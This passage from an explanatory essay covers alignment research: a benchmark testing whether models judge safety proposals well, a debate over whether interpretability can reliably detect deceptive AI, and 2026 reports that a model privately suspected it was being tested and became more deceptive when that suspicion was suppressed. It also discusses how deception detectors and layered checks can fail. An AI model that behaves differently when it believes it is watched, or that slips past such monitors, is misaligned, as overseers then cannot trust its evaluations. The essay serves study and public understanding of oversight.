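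Much alignment research has no such score. Someone has to decide which of two projects is worth a year's work before anyone has done either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

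Newer models did no better. In a rerun reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it. These models are far better at mathematics and programming than those of a year earlier, so gains in general ability don't seem to improve this kind of judgement.

The test also depends on the experts being right. They would presumably be wrong about some pairs, since even humans would match the labels only about three-quarters of the time. If a future model agreed with the experts on half the pairs, it might have poor judgement, or it might have detected something in the other half that they missed, and people couldn't tell which from its score alone. People could check a counterexample in mathematics, but to judge a research proposal they would have to wait for the results or examine the model's reasons, and they would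 need some assurance that those were its real reasons.

### How far researchers can see inside a model

*Interpretability* researchers try to provide that assurance by studying a model's internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for this work on the grounds that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so nobody designed the mechanisms inside or can predict everything they will do. He wanted something like a brain scan that could find a tendency to lie or seek power even if the model's behaviour looked fine, and he set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

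Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that such reliability was possible. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current tools capture only part of what happens in a model and make errors that are hard to measure. Showing that something is absent is especially difficult, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed the components that matter. Nanda didn't think testing behaviour would be reliable enough either, and he recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several. If three checks each missed 20% of deceptive behaviour and failed independently, all three would miss only 0.8%. But a model capable enough to get past one check may also be good at getting past the others, so the true figure would probably be higher.

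Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models. They proposed instead to work on specific safety problems, measure whether their methods helped, and try simple methods first. They disagree with Amodei partly about how much a developer has to know. Amodei wants to be able to find most of what could be wrong with a model, while Nanda's team would be satisfied with tools that answer a particular question better than the alternatives.

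The progress of 2026 looks more like the second. In April, Anthropic's tools found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it in its reasoning, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports. Researchers could not have learned this from the model's answers or its chain of thought. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model became slightly but consistently more deceptive and more willing to help with misuse, according to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*. Tampering with a model's internals could have side effects unrelated to suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. But it gives developers a way to check a good result that they didn't have when they could only watch what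 a model did.

The later figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 came from a similar method. An investigator examined each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge model scored the findings. The figure therefore depends on the tools and on the investigator and judge, whose mistakes are also hard to measure.

Even an imperfect detector can narrow the search for deception. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies, 100 of them deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of the deceptive replies but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 10,100 replies, of which 90 would be deceptive. Reviewers could find most of the deception by reading about 1% of the replies. But more than 99% of the flags would be wrong, and ten deceptive replies would be missed, so the detector alone couldn't establish whether a model is deceptive.
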